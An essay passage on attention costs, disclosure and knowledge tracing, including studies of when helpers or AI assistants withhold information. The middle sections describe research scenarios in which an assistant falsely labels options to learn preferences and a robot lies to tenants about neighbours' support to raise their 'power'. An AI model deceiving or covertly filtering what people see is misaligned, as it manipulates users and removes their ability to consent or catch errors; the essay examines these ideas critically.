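| 10 | 2% | 0.20 |

Under these assumptions, adding a fourth alert reduces the total number the doctor acts on. With six alerts, the doctor acts on no more of them than with one, and the chance that they act on the most important one falls from 50% to 8%. The real drop may be smaller, because visits with many alerts probably also involve sicker patients and busier doctors. Still, a helper who adds a minor warning to an important one has to consider how much attention it will draw away from the important one.

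### Attention as if it had a price

Ignoring a message can be a sensible choice. In the theory of *rational inattention*, which the economist Christopher Sims developed in 2003, people choose what to attend to as if attention had a price. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, describe a person who chooses how closely their action y should depend on the state of the world x. The person maximises

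E[U(y, x)] − λ I(y; x),

where the first term is the average payoff and λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of information. I is the quantity used to define empowerment. There it measured how much a person's actions can show up in the world, and here it measures how much the world shows up in the person's actions.

Suppose someone has to choose between two insurance plans. One is better by an amount G, and they have no idea which. The best strategy is to read just closely enough to pick the better plan with probability

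e^(G/λ) / (e^(G/λ) + 1).

If G is $100 and λ is $50, they pick the better plan 88% of the time. If the plans differ by only $20, they attend less closely and pick the better one 60% of the time. If the difference is $100 and a clearer comparison halves λ to $25, they pick the better plan 98% of the time. This chooser is Boltzmann-rational with β equal to 1/λ, which gives one theoretical reason why making information easier to read would reduce people's errors.

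The theory also predicts when people won't read at all. Suppose the person starts out believing, with probability p, that the first plan is better. They consider the second plan only if

p e^(−G/λ) + (1 − p) e^(G/λ) > 1,

which simplifies to p/(1 − p) < e^(G/λ) when they favour the first plan. With G at $100 and λ at $50, anyone who is more than about 88% sure ignores the comparison. If the plans differ by $200, only people who are more than 98% sure ignore it.

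Someone who is 95% sure that the wrong plan is best skips the message that would correct them because, by their own estimate, reading it isn't worth the effort. A helper can make them more likely to read it by shortening it or by opening with what is at stake, such as "You may be paying $200 too much."

The theory assumes that people know roughly how much they would gain from reading, but an unaware tenant has no reason to think that a letter about inspections matters to them. People also can't fully control their attention. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz distinguish deliberate attention from the kind that a sudden sight or sound captures automatically, as the blurred notifications did. A message can take up someone's attention even when they decide to ignore it.

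### Drug warnings in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, hospital software often shows a warning. Doctors override about 80% of these warnings, according to O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*. The rate ranged from 55% to 96% across individual studies. A smaller meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), puts the average at 90%.

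When doctors ignore warnings that matter, many people blame *alert fatigue*, which comes from seeing too many warnings or too many irrelevant ones. In a survey reported in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76% of doctors found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by the number and 55% admitted dismissing some without reading them.

But a high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue. A doctor may know about an interaction, decide that both drugs are needed and plan to monitor the patient. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the rate of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3% to over 90%. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 earlier reviews and found only one that included a way to tell whether doctors had alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses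 from an established baseline.

Ray and colleagues also point out that if doctors overrode alerts because they were tired, we would expect them to override all kinds at similar rates. In one study they discuss, the rates varied a lot by type, so doctors may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions in particular. If so, stating the danger more clearly might help more than cutting the number of alerts.

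Hospitals have tried cutting the number of alerts doctors receive. One removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, and *Physicians’ Perspectives* reports no significant change in what doctors prescribed. The removed alerts apparently had little effect on prescribing, but the result doesn't show that doctors paid more attention to the remaining ones.

A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units had a better result. The units switched, one after another, to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. The number of these combinations that patients received fell by 12%, after adjustment for differences between units and over time. However, four of the units had not used drug-combination alerts before, so the trial partly tested adding a few relevant warnings, not just removing irrelevant ones.

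A single well-aimed alert can have a large effect. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes an alert for doctors treating sinus infections. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% after the alert was introduced, and doctors typically took seven seconds to acknowledge it. The study had no randomised comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the rise.

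Better prescribing does not necessarily lead to better health. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a useful reduction or some increase in these interactions.

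### Disclosures that the law requires

Lawmakers often respond to gaps in people's knowledge by requiring companies to disclose more, but reading disclosures takes time. In 2008, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that a typical privacy policy ran to about 2,500 words, which takes between 8 and 14 minutes to read at the speeds Brysbaert reports for most adults. They also estimated that an American would spend roughly 200 hours a year reading the policies of all the websites they visited, if they read each policy once a year.

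The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that laws that require disclosure rarely work. For disclosure to work, lawmakers have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them well, and people have to read, understand and use them. They distinguish between overload, when a single document is too long, and accumulation, when there are too many documents. Even if a lease came with a perfect one-page summary, the tenant would still have bank terms, insurance terms and dozens of privacy policies to read.

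Shortening each document therefore solves only part of the problem, and it may remove information that a particular person needs. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also worry that lawmakers choose disclosure because it is cheap and uncontroversial, and neglect measures that would protect people better.

George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman were more hopeful in *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (2014). They accept that people often miss or misread disclosures, but argue that simple, standardised and vivid ones can work, especially when people get them while deciding. The Medicare letter supports this view. It compared drug plans using each recipient's own costs and led more people to switch.

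They also argue that disclosure can change what sellers do even when buyers take little notice. After the United States began requiring food labels to list trans fats in 2006, many manufacturers reduced or removed them, so shoppers who never read a label benefited too. But in some experiments, advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who had not.

Evidence about how disclosure affects sellers needs careful checking. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and in an influential study, Jin and Leslie credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. In 2019 Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found the same pattern in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across the region before the Los Angeles grades began, so the later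 fall was not evidence that the grades worked.

The two sides agree that handing people more text is often useless. But requiring landlords to publish inspection records can help tenants who never read them, if landlords repair their boilers to avoid publishing a bad record.

### When explanations get in the way

Guidance that helps beginners can waste the time of people who already know the material, and can also make them learn less. The loss in learning is called the *expertise reversal effect*. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes research in which line-by-line explanatory notes on Shakespeare helped novices, while experts did better without them.

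Beginners need an explanation because they can't yet organise the facts themselves. People who know more already have a way of organising them, and have to check the explanation against it. Malamed, in *Novice Versus Expert Design Strategies*, explains that this checking uses mental effort they could have spent on something new.

The most recent meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff and colleagues in 2025, combined 176 results from 60 experiments with 5,924 people. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports that with more support, students with little prior knowledge learned more, by 0.505 standard deviations, while students with a lot of prior knowledge learned less, by 0.428. If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with more support did better than about 69% of beginners with less, and the average knowledgeable student with less support did better than about 67% of those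 with more.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much more people learn when a helper knows which of them are beginners. Suppose half the people who ask for help are beginners. Giving everyone the full explanation instead of the short one raises average learning by only 0.04 standard deviations, because the knowledgeable half lose almost as much as the beginners gain. Giving the full explanation only to beginners raises it by 0.25. If a helper can't tell the two groups apart, the full explanation is better when more than about 46% of people are beginners.

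People don't divide neatly into experts and beginners, and the same person can be an expert on leases and a beginner on boilers. The effect was weaker in languages and the humanities, and few of the experiments involved primary-school children. The experiments measured learning, but a tenant with a cold flat may just want to know where to send the letter. An expert who can skip an explanation may also lose less than one who has to work through it.

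But the experiments do show that the same explanation can help one person and hinder another. A helper can ask a tenant, "Have you dealt with the housing inspectors before?" This takes a few seconds, and the helper can then decide whether to explain how inspections work or just give the address.

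## Can holding information back help the person?

Skipping an explanation does no harm to someone who already knows the subject. Leaving out a fact that is true, relevant and new to the person is harder to justify. Good's theorem implies that leaving it out can't help on average, but the theorem assumes that reading takes no time or effort, that people make no mistakes in choosing, that nobody else reacts to the person being informed, and that beliefs affect the person only through their choices. When one of these assumptions fails, a person can sometimes do better with less information.

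### When attention is costly

*Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) assumes that reading takes effort. In its model, a well-meaning helper decides what information to make available, and the person then decides how much of it to take in. The helper wants the person to choose well but gives no weight to the effort of reading.

They prove that offering all the information is best in every problem of this kind only if there is a single issue, meaning two possible states of the world to tell apart. With two states, information can only help the person tell one from the other. With three or more, the person also chooses which distinctions to learn, and a helper can sometimes improve their decisions by withholding one of those distinctions.

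The same economists give an example in *Optimal Attention Management* (2022). A student takes an exam in which each statement is true, false or uncertain. They answer with a number from −1 (false) to 1 (true), where 0 means uncertain, and lose the square of the distance from the correct answer. A student who answers 0.5 to a true statement therefore loses 0.25 marks. Studying also takes effort, which the model counts as a loss of κ (kappa) times the squared distance between the student's beliefs before and after studying.

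Suppose the three answers are equally common and κ is 1. A student who learns nothing answers 0 every time and loses an average of 0.67 marks per statement. If the teacher offers everything, the student does best, after accounting for effort, by learning only enough to answer ⅔ or −⅔. They get the direction of every true or false statement right but never learn to recognise the uncertain ones, and lose an average of 0.22 marks.

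If the teacher reveals only whether each statement is false, the student answers −1 to the false ones, losing no marks, and 0.5 to the rest, losing 0.25 marks on each. The average loss falls to 0.17 marks, but the student works harder.

| What the teacher offers | Marks lost | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Everything | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Only whether a statement is false | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

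By withholding information, the teacher gets better marks out of the student but leaves them worse off by their own reckoning. This is true whatever the numbers, because a student who is offered everything could choose to learn only which statements are false, and doesn't. Withholding therefore helps the student only if they put too little weight on marks or too much on effort. That may be true of a patient who skims the warnings on a dangerous drug, but it is less likely of a tenant who has decided that a small refund isn't worth an evening's reading.

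Making the material easier to learn works better than hiding part of it. If clearer teaching halved κ, the student would be only just willing to learn everything, so they would lose no marks and their total cost would fall to 0.33.

In some versions of the problem, the person has to make an effort to understand the helper's message. Bloedel, in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, explains that a well-meaning helper should then give a plain recommendation when the right choice is clear and full details when it isn't. The helper would tell a tenant whose building is obviously covered to write to the inspectors, but would give a tenant with a doubtful case the facts on both sides.

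### When an assistant hides things to help

An AI assistant that shares a person's goals exactly can still have reason to obscure what the person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, identify three incentives for doing so.

Holding information back can help when the assistant knows something it cannot say. Suppose a programmer opens a list of versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions work with the programmer's other software but can only delete lines from the list, so it deletes the versions that don't work. An assistant that can send messages doesn't need to delete anything, because it can tell the programmer which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds in general, but they caution that real messages take time and that people may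 misunderstand them.

An assistant may also hide things to find out what someone wants. Suppose a programmer is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to pick a machine for them, and it doesn't know whether they prefer ones with graphics chips. So it falsely labels one of the two as a graphics machine and watches which one they choose. Emmons and colleagues show that the incentive to do this disappears when the person and the assistant can communicate freely, but they note that asking about every decision would be cumbersome. An assistant could often ask once and remember the answer instead.

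The remaining incentive comes from human error. A Boltzmann-rational person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual tells them which setting is better and by how much. A summary tells them only which is better, so they expect it to be worth 4. The model then gives these results:

| β | What the person reads | Picks the better setting | Average payoff |
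|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summary | 98% | 3.93 |
| 1 | Full manual | 87% | 3.86 |
| 0.5 | Summary | 88% | 3.52 |
| 0.5 | Full manual | 80% | 3.71 |

People in this model make more mistakes when less is at stake. With β at 1, someone who reads in the manual that the difference is 1 picks the better setting 73% of the time. With the summary, they treat every choice as worth 4 and rarely make a mistake. With β at 0.5, they still pick the better setting more often after reading the summary, but they make enough mistakes on the choices worth 7 to end up worse off. A helper who overestimated this person's β would withhold the stakes when knowing them would help.

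Emmons and colleagues introduce the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread. But the calculation doesn't use the manual's length, so we can learn little about long documents from the result. They suggest testing such results with people in future work.

In one simulation, an assistant could hide some of five products from a person who was about to choose one. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for the person. When the assistant knew nothing that the person didn't, each extra product it hid made the average outcome worse.

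Hiding something can inform people if they know the rule behind it. If the programmer knows that the assistant deletes exactly the versions that don't work, they can tell from the short list which versions work, but they couldn't tell that from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal arrangement in which the assistant's overall rule does not interfere with what the person can learn. The proof assumes that the person knows the rule and responds to it perfectly, so it does not cover the error-prone chooser. But it suggests that real assistants could take the simple precaution of stating the rule, as in "Seven versions hidden because they don't work with your software."

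### When other people react

Knowledge can hurt the people who gain it when others change their behaviour in response. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes a game in which two players guess the colour of a card, the second after hearing the first's guess. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player names the other colour and each can expect $3, but when both know it, both name it and get $2 each.

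Yet either player would gain by being the only one to learn the colour in secret. The first would get $6, or the second would average $4, in either case at the other's expense. So a helper who advises several people can't judge a message only by what it would do for one of them.

Sometimes the harm comes from others knowing that a person will be informed. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, describe two competing firms that each decide how much to produce. If the second firm can see the first firm's decision before making its own, the first produces more, because it knows that the second will then cut back. In the standard textbook case, the second firm's profit falls by about 44%. The second firm would do better if it could convince the first that it will ignore what it sees, but it cannot.

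Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that insurance can fail in a similar way. Suppose ten people know that one of them, chosen at random, will lose $100,000. They can each agree to pay $10,000 towards the loss. But if everyone learns who it will be before they agree, the other nine have no reason to sign. Friedman, in *How Knowing More Can Make Us Worse Off*, warns that accurate genetic tests could damage life insurance and leave people worse off overall. But *The Two Faces of Information* notes that public information also helps people protect themselves.

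These cases do not justify withholding information in general. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples in which information helps everyone, only the person who receives it, only the person who doesn't, or nobody. Morris and Shin (2002) showed that more precise public announcements can do harm when people want to match one another as well as be right. But *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) points out that full disclosure is still the best policy in that model. It also cites Svensson's finding that more precise announcements are harmful only in very special circumstances.

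In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir study an outsider, or "maven", who knows more than the players in a game and can bring about different outcomes by choosing what to tell them. An AI system that advises many people could be in that position, and if it is built to maximise people's power, it may have reason to mislead them.

Heitzig and Potham concede that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when accurate beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. Suppose a landlord will repair the boiler only if ten tenants sign a complaint, and each tenant would sign only if they expected nine others to. Few expect this, so too few sign. If a robot told each tenant that nine neighbours had already signed, the lie might get the boiler repaired.

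Telling the truth can sometimes work as well as lying. In the Saudi trial by Bursztyn and colleagues, husbands changed what they did after learning what their neighbours thought. The robot could likewise tell the tenants that most of their neighbours would sign if others did. A lie would achieve more only if the neighbours were unwilling.

To discourage such lies, Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty that grows with the gap between how people expect others to behave and how the robot's model predicts they will. This would also reward the robot for sharing its predictions. But the penalty would not apply to a lie about whether the inspection rules cover the building, and a large enough gain in people's power could outweigh it. They are unsure whether such manipulation is undesirable, since the robot would do it only to raise people's total power. That defence works only if the robot measures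 power correctly, and it doesn't account for what happens when the tenants compare what they were told.

### When a person would rather not know

The formula for the value of information counts only the effects of beliefs on decisions, but a belief can hurt even when it changes no decision. For example, a genetic test can tell healthy people whether they carry the gene that causes Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease with no cure.

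Whether people want to know about their future depends on the subject. *Genomic information and a person's right not to know* cites a study in which 85% to 90% of people did not want to know about future bad events, such as divorce, but it also reports that most people would want their genetic test results. *1993–2014* reports that among 120 people who applied for the Huntington's test in Genoa, 65% said they needed to know or wanted less uncertainty, and 43% wanted to plan their future. The main reason they gave against testing was the difficulty of accepting a bad result, and 50 of the 120 did not complete the process.

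Many ethicists defend a right not to know. *A principle‐based framework for disclosing a psychosis risk diagnosis* notes that a European convention on medicine includes this right in the same article as the right to be informed. One argument for the right is that the news may cause psychological harm. *Incidental findings of uncertain significance* discusses another argument, that people may give up things they enjoy because of a small or unclear risk. For example, someone might stop hiking because of an ambiguous genetic result.

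Critics argue that the right to refuse information is incoherent because its defenders appeal to autonomy, but people who refuse information are less able to make autonomous decisions. Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, answers that refusing a genetic test does not undermine self-authorship, which she considers a key part of autonomous decision-making.

The idea of effective control helps explain why both sides are partly right. A person might want to live without knowing, and telling them the result makes that permanently impossible. Not telling them makes other goals harder to reach, such as taking the disease into account when planning a career or deciding whether to have children. A helper can't know which goal matters more to the person without asking them.

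The right not to know gives little support to a helper who stays silent without asking. *The Right to Know* argues that the usual grounds for a right not to know also imply a right to know. In a survey of patients at risk of psychosis and their caregivers, everyone wanted some information about the risk at some point, and 57% of the patients wanted it as early as possible.

If doctors ask "Do you want to know?" only when a test result is bad, the question reveals the result. They can avoid this by asking everyone before the test.

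Before a robot carries out an irreversible command, it may be worth checking that the person didn't give it by mistake. Heitzig and Potham calculate how often the robot should ask for confirmation. If the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay carries a 1% penalty, asking once is best. Asking more often mainly gives the person more chances to make a mistake.

### Should a helper hide things without being asked?

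The case for withholding information is strongest when someone has little time, the stakes are high and the helper knows far more than they do. A doctor in an emergency may rightly give one instruction and leave out the alternatives. In ordinary conversations, the helper usually has time to say more, and several objections to withholding information become harder to answer.

*The helper may misjudge the person.* In the exam example, hiding part of the material raises the student's score by 0.06 marks per statement if κ is 1. If κ is 0.5 or less, the student would have learned everything, so hiding part of it lowers their score by 0.17 marks per statement. A teacher who can't tell which kind of student they have should therefore be at least 75% sure that κ is 1 before hiding anything, even if they ignore the student's effort. Outside the exam, people also have more than one goal. A tenant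 who wanted heat last week may want a refund this week, and a helper who kept only the facts about getting heat may have removed the ones the tenant needs to get a refund.

*The person can't consent to filtering they don't know about.* They can agree in advance to a general rule, such as "show me only the options that are free". But if the helper filters without telling them, they can't object or notice a mistake.

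*Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) shows that even a sender who wants the best for a reader has reason to exaggerate unless bound by a rule. Readers who discover this will trust the sender less and discount what they are told, including urgent warnings. A helper who distorts the truth to get attention can end up like the less reliable neighbour in the earlier example, whose answer was no use to the tenant.

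People also can't easily tell filtering meant to help them from filtering that serves whoever does it. Bloedel explains that a shop seeking revenue may do best by showing details that distract customers from a product's faults. Hébert and Zhong (2026), in *Engagement Maximization*, find that a platform seeking to hold people's attention does best by sending rare but decisive signals, which keeps users uncertain until one arrives. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future AI systems could disclose when they are hiding something and let users override it.

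### Ordering, summarising, layering and asking

A helper can reduce how much attention information requires while keeping all of it available. They can put the most useful fact first, summarise the rest, place details behind a link (*layering*) or ask what the person wants to know.

In the exam model, a link to the full material would undo the teacher's gain. The student would open it, go back to the answers they preferred, and again lose 0.22 marks per statement instead of 0.17. But the student's total loss, counting effort, would fall from 0.50 to 0.44. By adding the link, the helper gives up a little accuracy and lets the person decide how much effort the question deserves. The model assumes that every distinction takes the same effort to learn, whereas a good summary can make the important ones easier.

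Layering can still hide information in practice. Many people read only the first few lines, so they may never see a remedy on the third page, especially if they don't already know it exists. The first layer should briefly name every option that might matter, for example, "You can ask the city to inspect, claim back rent or end the lease." The forms, deadlines and exceptions can go behind links.

Corrections of false beliefs also belong in the first layer. A tenant who is sure the lease makes them pay for boiler repairs has no reason to open a page called "Who pays for repairs?"

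Layering doesn't solve the problem of other people's reactions, because the harm comes from what others learn or expect. A helper can still tell the tenant about the risk along with the option, for example by saying that the landlord may find out about a complaint and explaining the law on eviction. The tenant can then decide whether to send the letter.

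## How can a helper estimate what a person already knows?

A short list of options can go to everyone, but a helper still has to decide which facts to explain to a particular person. Explaining a fact takes up attention whether or not the person knows it already, and helps only if they don't. Let p be the chance that they already know it, G what they would gain by learning it, and c the attention cost. The helper should mention the fact when

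(1 − p) G > c.

Suppose a fact is worth 10 points to someone who doesn't know it, and hearing it is a burden of 1 point to anyone. If there is a 79% chance that the person knows it, telling them brings an average gain of 0.21 × 10 = 2.1 points, so the helper should speak. At 95% the gain is only 0.5, so the helper should stay silent. The gain equals the burden at 90%.

The helper rarely needs a good estimate for short messages. The ten-second message about housing inspectors, for example, was worth $150 to a tenant who needed it, so a city could send it to everyone even if very few tenants needed it. But if providing the same $150 benefit took half an hour of explanation, and the tenant's time was worth $15 per half hour, the helper should skip it for anyone who is more than 90% likely to know the material.

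### Learning from right and wrong answers

Designers of tutoring software have worked on this estimate for decades. They call it *knowledge tracing*: updating a *knowledge state*, the running estimate of which facts or skills a person has, from their answers over time. Corbett and Anderson introduced the classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, in 1994. It treats each skill as either mastered or not mastered. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, list the four numbers it needs for each skill:

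- the *prior*, the chance that the person had mastered the skill before the first question
- the *learning* rate, the chance that someone who hasn't mastered it does so between one question and the next
- the *guess* rate, the chance that someone without the skill answers correctly
- the *slip* rate, the chance that someone with the skill answers wrongly

Suppose a tenant is working through practice cases about who has to pay for a repair. The prior is 0.4, the learning rate 0.15, the guess rate 0.2 and the slip rate 0.1. The tenant gets the first case right. They may have known the rule and avoided a slip, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, or not known it and guessed, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The chance that they knew it is therefore

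0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75.

They may also have learned the rule from the case, which raises the estimate to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.79. If they had got the case wrong, the same steps would have given 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48) = 0.08, or 0.22 after allowing for learning.

The table applies the rule for when to speak, with an explanation that is worth 10 to someone who needs it and costs 1.

| The tenant's answers so far | Estimate after the last answer | Estimate after learning | Average gain from explaining | Explain? |
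|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.40 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Wrong | 0.08 | 0.22 | 7.8 | Yes |
| Right | 0.75 | 0.79 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Right, right | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.5 | No |
| Right, right, wrong | 0.71 | 0.76 | 2.4 | Yes |

A helper can stop explaining once the tenant has given two right answers. One isn't enough, because the tenant might have guessed. If the tenant then gets the third case wrong, the explanation is worth giving again.

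The classic method assumes that people never forget a skill they have mastered. That may be reasonable during an hour of practice, but it is a poor assumption for an assistant that talks to someone again after three months, because people in the experiments on house prices and recessions quickly lost what they had learned.

### What neural networks added

*Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) replaced the separate calculation for each skill with one neural network that takes a student's whole history as input. The network predicts how the student would do on every exercise, and nobody has to label which skill each exercise needs.

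They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The network scored 0.86 on data from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, where the best earlier result was 0.69. It scored 0.85 on Khan Academy data, where the Bayesian method scored 0.68.

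*When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* reports that later researchers found a smaller advantage than this. Khajah and colleagues looked for what the network captured and the Bayesian method missed. For example, students who did well on their first few skills tended to do well on the next one (correlation 0.39), but the Bayesian method starts over for each skill. When the researchers extended the Bayesian method to allow for differences in ability, forgetting and overlap between skills, it performed as well as the network. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* reports that another set of extensions came within 0.04 AUC of the best models on seven of eight real datasets.

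The network is also harder to interpret. For 50 skills, the Bayesian method has 200 adjustable numbers, each with a plain meaning such as "the chance of a slip in long division", while the network has about 250,000. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) explains that nobody can read a student's mastery of a skill directly from the network's internal state. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) describes a correction for cases in which the original network lowered its estimate after a right answer or raised it after a wrong one. A helper that relies on such a network may be unable to tell someone why it skipped an explanation.

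A high AUC also doesn't guarantee good decisions about when to speak. AUC depends only on how a model ranks its predictions, whereas the rule uses the actual probability. If a model put everyone's chance of knowing a fact halfway between the true figure and 100%, its AUC wouldn't change, but it would estimate 90% for someone whose true chance was 80%, and the helper would stop explaining too soon.

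### Tracing knowledge in a conversation

People who talk to an assistant seldom answer questions that can be marked right or wrong. But a tenant who writes "the landlord's engineer can't come until March, so I'm looking for someone cheap" gives some evidence of what they know.

Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, made what they believe was the first attempt to trace knowledge in open-ended tutoring conversations. To turn free text into something like marked answers, they had the language model GPT-4o judge whether each of the student's replies was correct. GPT-4o then identified the mathematical skills each exchange required, using a standard American list and narrowing down from broad areas. Mathematics teachers who checked a sample gave the judgments of correctness an average score of 0.93 out of 1.

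They then trained a smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to read a conversation up to the tutor's latest question and estimate the student's mastery of each skill involved. They used the average of these estimates as the chance that the student would reply correctly. In one conversation, a student had to find a point that divides a line in the ratio three to one, and correctly worked out the line's length. When the tutor asked how to use that length, the model lowered its estimate for the ratio skill from 0.62 to 0.35. The student then answered incorrectly, dividing by three instead of four.

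On conversations in which GPT-3.5 played the student, the trained model had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for Bayesian knowledge tracing. On 153 conversations between real students and Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.53. But the trained model correctly predicted whether a real student's reply would be right only 58.0% of the time, barely better than the 57.8% it would have achieved by always predicting a correct reply. It could rank replies by how likely they were to be correct, but it was little use for predicting whether any one student would succeed.

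Estimating what a student knows from real conversations is difficult, partly because they are short. Conversations with Khanmigo had only four or five usable exchanges on average, and the data did not show which conversations came from the same student. Students also asked their own questions, skipped ahead or requested a different problem. GPT-4o judged each reply after seeing the whole conversation, including later messages that an assistant would not yet have seen.

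A wrong reply may also mean that the question was hard. Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, therefore estimate the student's ability θ (theta) and the question's difficulty d separately, and calculate the chance of a correct reply as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − d))),

where α sets how much the gap between them matters. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. This improved AUC only slightly, from 0.649 to 0.653 on real tutoring and from 0.760 to 0.766 with simulated students, but it lets a tutor see whether the model expects a mistake because the student is weak or because the question is hard.

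Huang and colleagues also value the new model because its estimates of ability rise smoothly, as theories of learning predict. In their main example, the estimate rises from 0.22 to 0.63 while the student gets four of five questions wrong. They see this as gradual learning with the tutor's help. But a model that simply raised its estimate as the conversation went on would produce the same pattern. A helper who trusted such a model might withhold an explanation the student still needed.

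### Can a language model do the tracing alone?

Three recent comparisons suggest that a general-purpose language model with no special training does poorly when it uses a person's history to estimate what they know, at least for mathematics exercises.

In *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 8B with a deep knowledge tracing network on ASSISTments data. The network had an AUC of 0.83. The language model's AUC was 0.69 and rose to 0.77 after training on student records. That training took 198 hours on two high-end processors, while the network took under a minute on an ordinary one.

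They also counted how often each model changed its estimate in the wrong direction, such as raising it after a mistake. The untrained language model did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. Training reduced this to 45%. The network had the lowest rate, 41%, but it is still hard to recommend to a tutor who wants to react to each answer.

Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, tested how well models predicted whether 64,000 answers by 1,600 students on a mathematics platform would be right. Specialised tracing models predicted correctly 72% to 73% of the time. GPT-4o-mini managed 58.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite managed 66.5%, the same as a baseline that used only how often students in general got each question right. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), larger open models predicted 52% to 56% of results correctly, little better than the 51.3% they would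 have scored by always predicting a right answer.

None of these comparisons included the strongest language models of 2026, so they can't show how well those would do. Hooshyar and colleagues also identified each exercise only by a number and the name of a skill, which gave the language model little text to reason about. The specialised models also had the advantage of training on data from thousands of other students. In the comparison by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, a very small language model trained the same way reached 71%, close to the specialised models. Much of the difference may therefore come from training on data about how students usually behave, which a general-purpose assistant could also learn from records of its own users.

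An assistant meeting someone for the first time faces a harder task than the models did in most of these tests. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave each model a student's first ten answers before asking for a prediction, and Scarlatos and colleagues left out the first reply in each conversation. Hooshyar and colleagues did measure early errors, and found that for students whose results were steady, the network was wrong about 30% of the time early in the record and 12% late in it. An earlier study found that neural networks did better than other methods partly because they made better predictions when a student was just starting a skill. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026) re-examined this with newer data in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* and found that performance varied with the pattern of practice and the type of problem.

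Few AI tutors use such estimates. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors built on language models. Only 20 explicitly modelled what the student knew, and 14 of those used the result to choose what the tutor did next.

### What a mastery score leaves out

Adak and colleagues point out that a mastery estimate doesn't measure misconceptions. Suppose two tenants both get the first practice case wrong, so their estimates fall to 0.08. One had no idea who pays for repairs and guessed, while the other is sure that whatever the lease says is binding. They need different messages, but a helper can't tell that from their scores.

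A false belief can also produce right answers. The second tenant will do well in every case where the lease agrees with the law. If the first two cases are like that, the estimate reaches 0.95 and the helper stays silent, even though the tenant would still pay for a new boiler if an invalid clause required it.

A helper can often learn more from the specific wrong answer a person gives than from the fact that it was wrong. In an example from Bhattacharyya and colleagues, six pencils cost £1.50 and a student must find the price of three. A student who answers "0.75p" has divided correctly but mixed up pounds and pence. Classic knowledge tracing records only that the answer was wrong, so a tutor might go back to teaching division. The platform had labelled such answers with the misconception behind them, which is possible when a question has four fixed options but much harder when people write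 their own answers. Huang and colleagues leave tracking misconceptions in conversation to future work.

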